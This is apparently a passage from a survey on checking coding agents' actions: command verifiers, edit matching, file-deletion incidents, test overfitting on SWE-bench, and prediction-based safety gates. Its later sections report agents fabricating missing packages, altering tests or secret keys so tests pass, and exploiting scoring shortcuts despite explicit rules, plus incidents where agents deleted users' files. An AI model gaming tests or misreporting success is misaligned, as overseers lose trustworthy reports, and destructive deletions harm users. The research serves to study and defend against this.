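Most of these invalid commands would also have failed cleanly without a verifier. If an agent types `grepp`, the shell prints "command not found" and nothing happens. The advance check is more useful when a line contains several commands. For example, `cpy -r photos backup; rm -r photos` is meant to copy a folder and then delete the original. The shell reports that `cpy` does not exist but still deletes the original, because a semicolon runs the next command even if the previous one fails. A verifier that looks up every program before the line runs would prevent the deletion. The 95.8% therefore measures how well the verifier recognizes invalid commands, not the share of silent failures it would prevent.

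### Abstaining on ambiguous options

All 198 wrong rejections involved real options that the extraction had missed. They were spread over 95 tools, with at most eight for any one tool. About 30% involved a single dash followed by several letters, which can be read in two ways. In `ps -ef`, the letters are two options, `-e` and `-f`, but in `find . -name report.txt`, `-name` is one option. Help texts often don't make clear which reading applies, so Althoubi had the verifier abstain on every option of this form. That cut wrong rejections from 10.0% to 7.0%.

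The abstaining verifier still caught 95.8% of invalid commands, but that share could not have fallen, because none of the benchmark's invented options had this form. If a real agent misspelled `-name` as `-nmae`, the verifier would let it through. The rule also would not help with `--colour`, which has two dashes.

For use with a live agent, Althoubi proposes a gate with two levels. A failed syntax or program check blocks the command, while a doubtful option only produces a warning, which the agent can ignore. The option check gives warnings for 7.0% of valid commands but never blocks them. The verifier uses no language model and takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command. The first time a tool is used, the verifier also has to read its help text, which can take a few seconds.

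Warnings are the better choice for options because real agents probably make far fewer of these errors than the benchmark contains. Four-fifths of the benchmark commands are invalid, but all 42 commands that Althoubi tried from a Claude model were valid. If one command in a hundred were invalid, then out of 1,000 commands the verifier would catch nine or ten of the 10 invalid ones and wrongly flag about 69 of the 990 valid ones, so roughly seven in eight alarms would be false. An agent that had to stop for every alarm would lose more time than it would have lost to the errors, at least where the invalid commands would have failed cleanly anyway.

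A language model reviewing the same commands might well recognize `--colour` from its training and avoid that wrong rejection. It would be less reliable on options that exist only in some versions of a tool, because the installed version has to be checked on the machine. Althoubi argues that a reviewing model costs more and can introduce new errors, but he reports no direct comparison.

### Edits that quote text and edits that give line numbers

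An agent that edits a file has to specify where the change goes. Suppose it reads a program and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. Before the edit takes effect, a colleague adds a line at the top of the file, which moves everything below it down by one. The edit still reports success, but it overwrites what used to be lines 39 to 51, deleting a line the agent meant to keep and leaving one it meant to replace.

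If the agent instead quotes the old text and supplies the new text, the software searches for the old text and finds it one line further down. If the colleague has rewritten that passage, the search finds nothing, and the agent gets an error and can read the file again.

Althoubi tested both approaches with 640 edits to 224 Python files. He expressed each edit in several formats and then disturbed the files by changing the indentation or by inserting or deleting lines above the target, which gave 23,040 trials in all. Every format in the table below worked perfectly on undisturbed files.

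| How the edit locates its target | Correct after a disturbance | Silently wrong after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spaces and indentation | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

A unified diff is the standard format programmers use to exchange changes. It gives line numbers and quotes a few lines around each change. GNU `patch`, the program that applies the diff, checks the quoted lines against the file. The range in the table reflects how strictly `patch` compared those lines.

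The line-number result comes from a one-line shift and follows almost by definition, because a line number contains nothing that software could compare with the file. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often files shift while real agents are working. An agent that rereads the file immediately before each edit will rarely have this problem, but one that plans ten edits from a single reading may cause it, because its first edit moves the lines that the others refer to.

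Althoubi also tested edits that replace a whole function, identified by its name. These edits changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in undisturbed files, because a Python file can contain several functions with the same name.

Quoted text can be ambiguous in the same way, since a line such as `return None` may occur many times in one file. The zeros in the table depend on the software refusing an edit when the quoted text matches more than one place. When Althoubi had the software take the first match, exact matching made wrong edits without reporting an error in 2.0% of trials, and matching that ignored spaces did so in 2.3%.

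### Refusing when the match is uncertain

As the table shows, approximate matching applied nearly all the edits, but it did much worse when an edit consisted of several separate pieces. Each piece then quoted less text, which made a false match more likely. Approximate matching refused none of these edits and silently misapplied 39.3% of them.

Althoubi's remedy, called Robust-Apply, adds conditions under which the software must refuse:

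1. If the quotation is too short, it refuses.
2. It looks for an exact match, then for a match that ignores spaces. If exactly one place matches, it applies the edit there.
3. Otherwise it scores the similarity of the possible places. It applies the edit to the best one only if that place scores at least 0.90 and beats the second best by at least 0.20.
4. In all other cases it refuses.

If the best place scores 0.95 and the second best 0.85, for example, the software rejects the edit because the two places are almost equally plausible. In 8,320 trials, this procedure made one silent error (0.01%), when `patch` accepted a diff at a shifted location under its looser setting. With moderate changes to the two thresholds, the error rate stayed at or below 0.05%.

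The drawback of Robust-Apply is that it refuses many edits. On disturbed files with a single change, it carried out 51% of the edits, compared with 98% for approximate matching. After each refusal, the agent has to read the file again and retry, which usually takes little extra work. Althoubi considers approximate matching acceptable where something later, such as tests run after the edit, will catch a wrong change. Automatic rollback can't be relied on for this, because it normally starts when an error appears, and a silent failure produces none.

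### Valid commands that should not run

None of these checks can establish whether the agent should carry out a well-formed command or edit. Althoubi also assumes that the agent makes honest mistakes and doesn't try to get around the check.

Willison (2025) recorded an example in December 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac by running `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but `~/` is shorthand for the user's entire home directory. The syntax is correct, `rm` exists, and both options in `-rf` are real, so the verifier would have let the command through.

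A rule against deleting anything outside the project directory would have caught this command, once the software had expanded `~/` to the full path. The rule works here because the command includes its targets, though in abbreviated form. When an agent writes a program to do the deleting, the command that runs it might not include the targets.

### The deletion of 48,000 files through folder links

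In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The press accounts all rely on that post, which has since been deleted, and on logs the developer shared, so the details are only as reliable as those sources.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyzes historical stock-options data. The agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the originals unchanged. Ten repairs went smoothly, but the eleventh required a fresh "mirror", a test copy of the project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the existing script, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh the old mirror in place, so the agent wrote a cleanup script to remove it.

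Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that redirects to another folder on the computer. Programs can open it like any other folder, but the files they find are stored in the folder it redirects to. These junctions led to the developer's live files.

*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes plus*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, identifies the fault in the agent's Python script. The script found the files to delete with `os.walk(..., followlinks=False)`. This function goes through a folder and everything beneath it, and `followlinks=False` keeps it from entering symbolic links, another kind of folder link. It recognizes these links with `os.path.islink`, which returns false for junctions, so the script entered each junction as if it were an ordinary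 folder and deleted what it found. According to TechRadar, the script had a safeguard, but it covered only the junction folders themselves and not the directories below them.

The script deleted 55,550 files, though it was meant to delete only the mirror's own 7,332. It also deleted most of the data kept by Git, the program that stored the project's earlier versions. Git's index still listed 7,221 file paths, but the files' contents were gone.

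Althoubi's checks, adapted to Windows, would have passed this. An agent can start such a script with a command as short as `python cleanup.py`, which has correct syntax, names a program that exists and has no options to check. The same three checks applied to the script's code would have passed it too, because `followlinks` is a real setting of a real function and `False` is a permitted value. The fault lay in how Python classifies junctions.

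Holmquist (2015) had described this behavior on Python's bug tracker eleven years earlier, in *os.walk always follows Windows junctions*, including the false result from `os.path.islink`. A language model reviewing the script could have recalled this and objected. The agent seems to have known that the mirror contained junctions, since it added the safeguard, so self-critique had a better chance of catching the problem here than when the decisive fact is missing from the context. But a reviewer who didn't know that `os.walk` follows junctions anyway would probably have taken `followlinks=False` as evidence that the script was safe.

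A list of the files to be deleted would have exposed the error without any knowledge of Python's exceptions, provided it gave each file's real location. Suppose `mirror\prices` was a junction to `project\prices`. If the agent had changed the script to print each path instead of deleting it, the output would have included `mirror\prices\2019.csv`, which looks like a file in the mirror. Only the total would have seemed wrong, at 55,550 files instead of 7,332. With the junction resolved, the same entry would have read `project\prices\2019.csv`. In all, 48,218 entries, or 87% of the list, would have pointed into the live project, and a rule against deleting anything outside the mirror would have stopped the script at the first of them.

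Python's `os.readlink` function can supply the real locations. It returns the folder that a junction leads to, as a participant explains in *Add os.junction & pathlib.Path.junction_to*, a discussion on Python's developer forum. The agent could also have used `shutil.rmtree`, Python's standard function for deleting a folder tree, instead of writing its own deletion loop. Sun (2021) notes in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows* that the function by then had code to treat junctions as links. It would have removed the 614 junctions without deleting the files in the folders they led to.

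A check on resolved targets works only for deletions that pass through it, and only if nobody redirects a link between the check and the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion that bypassed the check. A developer, Sebastien Guillemot, had asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files that agents leave behind. During a test, the script's safeguard correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target. The test then ran its own cleanup step, which reused the same variable name and deleted the home directory without calling the safeguard. Guillemot recovered most of his data from other records. A guard that inspects only shell commands could have missed the deletion too. Operating system file permissions can cover such cases because they apply to every deletion a program attempts, including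 those in its test code.

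## Code changes: what passing tests show and miss

Althoubi's checks can confirm that an edit lands in the right place in a file, but not that the edited program works. Programmers run tests to find that out. In Python, for example, the assertion `assert total([2, 3]) == 5` runs the function `total` on a short list and raises an error unless it returns 5.

A coding agent usually reads a description of a bug or a missing feature, edits the code, runs some tests and reads the output. When a test fails, the output normally identifies the assertion that failed and often includes the value the program returned, which the model could otherwise only have predicted. The agent then revises the code and reruns the tests until they pass or it reaches a step limit. The result is a patch, a set of edits to the project.

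Passing a test suite shows only that the code satisfies the suite's assertions. A version of `total` that returns 5 for every list would pass the test above. Tests can also reject good patches, for instance when an assertion requires one exact wording of an error message and the patch uses another.

### Existing, self-written and hidden tests

Most projects have tests that their developers wrote to protect working features. Running these tests can reveal that a patch has broken one of those features. They seldom cover a newly reported problem, since a test that did would already have been failing.

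The agent can also write its own tests. It often starts by writing one that reproduces the reported problem, then edits the code until that test passes.

Researchers score agents with hidden tests. SWE-bench, the best-known such benchmark, takes real issues from open-source Python projects, along with the tests that developers changed or added when they fixed them. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests, which the benchmark runs after the agent submits a patch. At least one test has to change from failing to passing, and tests that passed before have to keep passing. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 issues that human reviewers screened for unfair tests.

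Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies of what passing tests establish. They distinguish tests whose results were available during the patch's development from tests held back until the end. Once an agent has revised a patch in response to a test, passing that test is no longer independent evidence that the patch is correct, even if an experienced developer wrote the test. Outside benchmarks there are usually no hidden tests, so when an agent reports that all tests pass, it normally means the tests it has been working toward.

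### Reflexion's results on code

In the 2023 Reflexion programming experiments, Shinn and colleagues had GPT-4 write a few tests for each problem, write a solution and run the tests. If any failed, the model wrote a reflection and tried again. Hidden tests determined the score.

On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests the model wrote. On MBPP, 16.3% of the solutions that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. When a wrong solution passed, the loop ended before the model could correct it.

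The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, on 50 hard HumanEval problems in Rust. On these problems, reflection helped only when the model also had test results. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. Reflection without tests lowered the score to 52%, because the model couldn't tell whether a solution already worked and made harmful changes. Tests without reflection left the score at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%.

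### Writing more tests and solving more issues

Current agents differ widely in how often they write tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analyzed 5,000 runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. In 3,000 of these runs, six models worked through a plain shell with a prompt that recommended testing edge cases but left the decision to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8% of the issues. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most issues of the six, 74.4%, and wrote new test files on 83.6% of tasks.

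These models differ in much more than their testing habits, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of writing tests. The researchers therefore reran four of them with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files.

| Model | Added instruction | Tasks where behavior changed as instructed | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
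| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

The number of issues solved changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. A modest loss is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a drop of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, but 54 issues changed outcome, 27 in each direction. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because each condition ran only once per issue.

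In this experiment, Chen and colleagues counted only new Python files with names typical of tests. An agent that wrote none could still run the project's existing tests or execute a few lines of code from the shell. The results therefore concern the value of extra test files for agents that already have other ways to check their work, and do not show that agents can do without running code.

Many of the test files also printed values that the model then had to judge for itself, where an assertion would have checked them against an expected result set in advance. In all five models that wrote enough files to analyze, statements that printed a value outnumbered assertions. On the issues it solved with test files, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 such statements and five assertions.

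An agent's own tests can be thorough in some respects and unreliable in others. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) compared Python test files from agents' and people's proposed changes to open-source projects. The agents' files covered about twice as many types of edge case, such as zeros and empty lists (0.62 per file against 0.32). They also had more features that can make a test flaky, so that it passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code (0.41 per file against 0.30). Both comparisons come from scanning the files for telltale patterns, so they don't measure how many bugs the tests would catch.

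### Tests that repeat the author's misunderstanding

Suppose an issue asks a program to accept assignments "until Friday", and the users mean to include Friday, but an agent thinks Friday is excluded. The agent writes code that rejects assignments handed in on Friday, and a test that expects them to be rejected. The test passes, but it confirms only that the code matches the agent's reading of the issue. Aksu's formula assumes that the verifier's errors are independent of the proposer's, but here the same misreading causes both.

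*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches pass AI-written tests but fail the benchmark's hidden tests. For 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test meant to reproduce the problem. Both used the same language model, but the test writer saw only the issue and the original code. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, and 50 of these (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, it was 58 of 176 (33.0%).

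The researchers then had the model revise the failed patches using the test and its output. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 more patches passed their generated test after revision, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. Revising against a narrow test therefore got more incorrect patches accepted than it repaired.

One of their examples comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Its administration pages displayed JSON, a common text format for data, as a Python dictionary with single quotation marks. The generated test checked only the one example given in the issue, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The revised patch converted the value to JSON and displayed a blank placeholder if the conversion failed. The hidden test included a value that cannot be converted and required its contents to appear anyway.

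These rates cover every way a generated test can fall short. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate shared misreadings from tests that checked too little, and they did not try tests from a different model. A different model's test could still repeat the mistake if the issue was misleading.

Generated tests can also reject correct patches. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment from SWT-Bench, a benchmark for test writing, in which researchers used generated tests to select among patches. The tests rejected four-fifths of the patches that were correct by the benchmark's standard, and 47.8% of the patches they accepted were correct. An operator can accept that loss only if correct patches are easy to produce.

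### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Some wrong patches pass even the developers' own tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written and SWE-bench Verified had scored as correct. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

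To look for errors that the developers' tests missed, the researchers gave a language model the agent's patch and the developers' patch and had it write tests that would pass with one and fail with the other. These tests showed a difference in behavior for 260 patches (29.6%). Since two correct patches can behave differently, the researchers inspected 77 of these cases by hand. They judged 22 patches certainly wrong and four correct, and could not settle the other 51. Extrapolating from the certain cases, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. The true share could be higher if some of the unsettled patches were also wrong.

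One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics program. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy gave an error when creating ordinary points, wrongly reporting that their coordinates were imaginary. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates. The developers instead corrected the check.

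Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found a higher figure by strengthening the tests. They had GPT-5 write tests for code that the developers' patch affected and existing tests missed. They also generated slightly faulty versions of the developers' patch and added tests to catch those that still passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

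A patch that fails a stronger test is not always wrong. In one Django issue, 25 patches failed the new tests because they could not handle a database password stored as a number. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a developer might accept such a patch. The researchers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 issues required incidental details of the developers' solution, and they corrected those tests. Even without those 53 issues, the new tests rejected 1,683 patches.

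METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used human review instead. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but roughly half of those that passed were not good enough to merge. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they would have merged only 68% of the human patches that the projects had accepted.

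Some of the rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions, which functional tests do not cover, so the result does not mean that half the patches gave wrong answers. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as human contributors normally do. The most recent agents were from late 2025.

Although tests miss some faults, a language model's opinion is not a better substitute for them. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared three model judges' verdicts with test results, using patches from 35 agents on 250 SWE-bench Verified issues. The judges accepted many patches that had failed the tests. Adjusted for differences between issues, their rate of wrong acceptance was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. This may be because stronger agents' failed patches look more like correct ones. The judges were also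 most lenient on issues that few other agents had solved, where a reliable check would be most valuable.

Most of the judges' disagreements with the tests were probably the judges' mistakes, though some of those failed patches may have been good. METR's maintainers reviewed a sample of failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

### Environments that only look complete

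A test result also depends on the environment the test runs in. Most Python projects need compatible versions of external packages, and agents increasingly install them. *SetupX*, a system for installing these packages, addresses how to tell when the installation is complete.

A static check can read the project's `import` lines, which load packages, and look for a matching installed package for each. *EnvBench* (2025) used such a check for Python because it is lighter than running test suites, but acknowledged that it would miss problems that appear only at runtime. For instance, a package may be installed while a compiled library it needs is missing.

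*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared setup tools' own measures of success with the researchers' verification on 100 Python projects. After setup with the EnvBench tool, 90% of the projects passed the static check, but only 38% passed when a verifying agent tried to import the packages inside the installed environment. Across three setup tools, the success rate by the tool's own measure was 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the verified rate.

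In that verification, one agent looks for defects in the finished environment by importing the main packages, trying documented commands and running the tests. A second agent then runs its own commands to confirm or dismiss each suspected defect. The EnvBench tool's pass rate under this fuller procedure also appears to be 38%, so failed imports may not account for the whole gap. *SetupX* itself passed on 92% of the projects, though its own developers designed the procedure.

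### Agents that alter what the tests measure

An agent that can edit the project or install software can also change what the tests measure. Matter (2026) studied this at Uppsala University in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, using repositories that no agent could set up legitimately. Each required a package the agent could not obtain, such as one on a company server it could not reach. If the tests passed, the agent must have fabricated a replacement or altered the tests.

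Matter ran Qwen3.5-Plus in *SetupX*. Without a rule against replacements, all 16 runs ended with passing tests. With a rule in the prompt that forbade replacements and required the agent to report failure instead, 15 of 24 runs still ended with passing tests. In some of these, the agent restated the rule and then described the replacement as a normal part of setting up the environment. It is uncertain whether the rule helps, because in a related experiment all 12 runs with the rule ended in fabrication.

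*SetupX* and another setup system, Repo2Run, recorded most of the fabricated setups as successes. Importing the packages reveals an incomplete installation, but a fabricated package can import without error. Fabrication also occurred outside artificial repositories. In one modified real project, the agent made up a missing secret key and changed a test to match it.

A flawed test setup can have a similar effect without any such behavior by an agent. Wu and colleagues describe an early automated program repair system in which the patched version of the programming language PHP helped run its own tests.

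### Rules and a way to report failure

Matter then built a simpler harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, to try countermeasures. Each figure below is how many of 16 runs ended with passing tests on two repositories that could not be set up legitimately.

| Countermeasure | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating, with the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
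| Same, with an explicit ban on replacements in the policy | 2 | 0 |
| Explicit ban in the prompt, with an instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Same, with the reporting tool and an automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool made no difference by itself, and neither model used it. An explicit ban was much more effective than a general policy. With the ban in the prompt but no reporting tool, Qwen3.5-Plus mostly avoided fabrication but kept working until it reached the step limit. With the tool and the automatic stop added, 15 of its 16 runs ended in a report of failure. In every run on a control repository that could be set up legitimately, the agents completed the setup, so the countermeasures did not make them give up too easily.

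The same combination did not automatically work in the other systems. When Matter added it to the existing interface of *SetupX*, 7 of 16 runs still passed. The number fell to zero when he made every action, including the report, available through the model's built-in tool-calling format. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still passed after that change. That number reached zero only when he also replaced the prompt and removed a repeated reminder to make the tests pass. He made these two changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. The experiments are small, with 16 runs per condition and at most two models, but they suggest that pressure to pass the tests can outweigh a rule.

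Matter also cites ImpossibleBench, in which tests contradict the written task. An instruction to stop and report the conflict reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks, but only from 66% to 54% on tasks in full repositories. When the agent could request human intervention, the rate on repository tasks fell to 9%.

Agents also exploit weak tests when an honest solution is available. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-analysis tasks with a visible test score and a shortcut that would raise that score without improving predictions on new data. Two model judges with access to scores on a hidden data set classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. A rule against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

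The baseline prompt asked only for a high score, so some of those runs arguably did what the user had requested, but the same can't be said of the runs with the rule. The researchers also tried having agents assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 56.3% with this self-assessment and 55.6% without it. In most of the runs classified as exploiting a shortcut, the agents' own records showed that they had recognized the problem. Self-critique failed here because agents submitted the result even after recognizing the problem.

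An operator can make this harder by keeping the decisive tests where the agent cannot edit them and restoring the project's original tests before the final run. Neither step would detect a fabricated package. Rebuilding the environment from the agent's recorded commands, as Repo2Run does, could recreate the fabricated package. The operator could check more directly by comparing each installed package with the copy from its official source, and rejecting the setup if that source is unavailable.

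## Running an action in a copy compared with predicting its effects

Agents can test code freely because a software project is easy to copy. An operator can test other actions the same way, by restoring a copy of the current state, running the action there and checking what changed before anything happens to the original. Having a model predict the changes takes fewer resources, but the prediction can be wrong if the model doesn't accurately represent how the system behaves. Results from a copy can also mislead the operator if the copy differs from the original.

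If the cleanup script that followed Windows junctions had run in an isolated copy of the whole computer, it would have deleted only the copied project, and comparing the disk before and after would have revealed the error. To predict the outcome, a model would have needed information about how Python treats junctions.

### Making the copy

Copying only the files is often not enough. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving and restoring sandboxes, treats the files on disk and the memory of the running programs as two interdependent parts of the state. If a sandbox restores only the files, a running program may still have contents in memory that no longer exist on disk, while restoring only the programs resumes them with files that have changed in the meantime. Saving a Docker container and restarting it, a common method, preserves the files but not the running programs. That could matter for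 `rm -r build`, because the directory it deletes depends on the shell's current directory, which is part of the running shell and isn't stored on disk.

The copy must also have no route back to the original. The mirror in the junction case was a test copy, but its junctions led to the live files. A forgotten network connection can have the same effect.

Some systems let the agent work in the copy and then make the copy real. In *Cordon* (2026), file changes go to a shadow version of the workspace, where the agent can see them and keep working. If the gate approves the changes, the software transfers them to the real workspace. Otherwise it discards them. *TClone* (2026) does something similar for a whole desktop. The operator gets the result that the gate examined, whereas rerunning the action might produce a different one. *Cordon* can undo only local changes that pass through it. *TClone*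 cannot take back an email or a payment, but it can restrict the copy's network access, delay external actions or require a person's approval.

A lighter method copies a description of the system instead of the system itself. The guard in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) keeps a graph of the relevant objects and their relations. It applies the proposed change to a temporary copy of the graph and checks the rules against that copy. If the graph lacks a fact a rule depends on, the guard returns "indeterminate". Like VAL, this guard can only be as accurate as its description of the world. Some tools also have a built-in dry run, which covers only the changes the tool itself would make.

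### Predicted tools and web pages

ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 in place of real tools. When an agent issued a command, GPT-4 wrote the output that the tool might have returned, so researchers could test the agent on risky tasks without building each environment. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu covered 311 tools with 144 test cases, and that testing took about 15 minutes where a real sandbox took about 8 hours. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. Reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real risks. That error rate is acceptable for screening, since a person can examine each reported failure, but a gate on live actions would act on the errors immediately.

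*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, a system that chooses actions on websites by predicting their effects. WebDreamer lists several possible clicks or entries, and a language model describes how the page would change after each. The model then rates each predicted outcome as completing the task, on track or wrong, and the agent carries out the action with the best average rating.

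On 233 tasks on copied websites, an agent that acted without looking ahead completed 17.6%, and WebDreamer, which predicts the effects of actions before choosing one, completed 23.6%. An agent that tried the alternatives on the copied sites, resetting them each time it backtracked, completed 26.2% but took four to five times as long as WebDreamer. This method was impossible on real websites, which an agent cannot reset after submitting an order. Predictions raised the completion rate on real websites from 26% to 37% on one benchmark and from 20.2% to 25.0% on another.

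When Gu and colleagues had the model rate the proposed actions directly, without predicting the resulting pages, most of the improvement disappeared, so the predictions helped beyond giving the actions a second review. The benefit also shrank when the model looked two or three steps ahead instead of one, because it generated follow-up actions that were not available on the predicted page.

### A gate that acts on predictions

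In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind for agents that operate a computer. In their example, an agent that has to get a Python project running changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project then runs, but package managers and other services that depended on the old version break, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A check of only the immediate effect would probably approve the change.

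Before each action, a language model receives the current screen as text, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts the immediate change and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any policies the action would violate. A fixed rule converts the violations into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the action, gives the agent the predicted consequences and has it revise its plan.

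With a GPT-4o agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor, the share of runs that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, and task completion rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions planted on websites, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which judges actions without predicting their results, reached 93% compliance and 24% completion on OS-Harm, and 92.9% compliance and 76.2% completion on WASP.

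There is much less evidence that prediction prevents delayed harm, which was the reason for looking ahead. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent already complied in 93.2% of runs without a guard, and prediction raised this to 100%. The percentages imply 44 such tasks, so the difference is three runs. A language model judged compliance. Completion also depended on the predictor's quality. With the four weakest predictors, it was between 19% and 24%, about the same as without a guard. Chen and colleagues found that open models without special training often mistook reasonable exploration for danger.

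A predictor of this kind reads the current state but predicts an action's consequences from what it learned in training. When the same model also takes the action, this is close to self-critique, except that the model has to write down the effects it predicts.

### Prediction absent, advisory or binding

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such predictions help in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital workflows, such as publishing a report or filing a complaint, with rules about which tools, records and information the agent may use. IS-Bench simulates household tasks, such as cleaning an electric fan.

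In the baseline, the agent acted without predictions. In the advisory setting, it could request a prediction about an action and could ignore the result. In the binding setting, a gate obtained a prediction for each eligible action and blocked the action if it looked too risky. The agent then had to propose a different action, which the gate also checked. By default, the same model acted and made the predictions.

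Each cell below gives safety first and completion second. For digital workflows, these are scores out of 100, with deductions for broken rules and partial credit for unfinished tasks. For household tasks, they are the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe, and the percentage that succeeded at all.

| Model | Digital, no prediction | Digital, advisory | Digital, binding | Household, no prediction | Household, advisory | Household, binding |
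|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 77.6 | 24.2 / 77.6 | 22.4 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 96.2 | 20.0 / 96.8 | 33.0 / 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 98.7 | 28.9 / 96.6 | 21.2 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 97.5 | 22.0 / 95.0 | 26.0 / 94.0 |

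Binding predictions raised the safety score of all four models on digital workflows, but GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6-Terra also completed noticeably less. On household tasks, only Gemini-3.7-Flash clearly became safer. The binding gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on digital workflows, averaged across models, and 3.2 times as many on household tasks.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Zhao and colleagues report baseline safety scores of 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 for Qwen3.5-27B on digital workflows. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a prediction in the advisory household setting, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points below its baseline. That drop must be due to chance or to the mention of the tool in its prompt. Gemini's household gain of 12.6 points is less likely to be noise.

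The binding gate improved safety less when a different model made the predictions. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety by 8.3 points when that model predicted for itself, but by only 2.7 points when Gemini-3.7-Flash predicted for it and 3.7 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. In Aksu's terms, a separate predictor's errors should be more independent, but any benefit from this was too small to show here.

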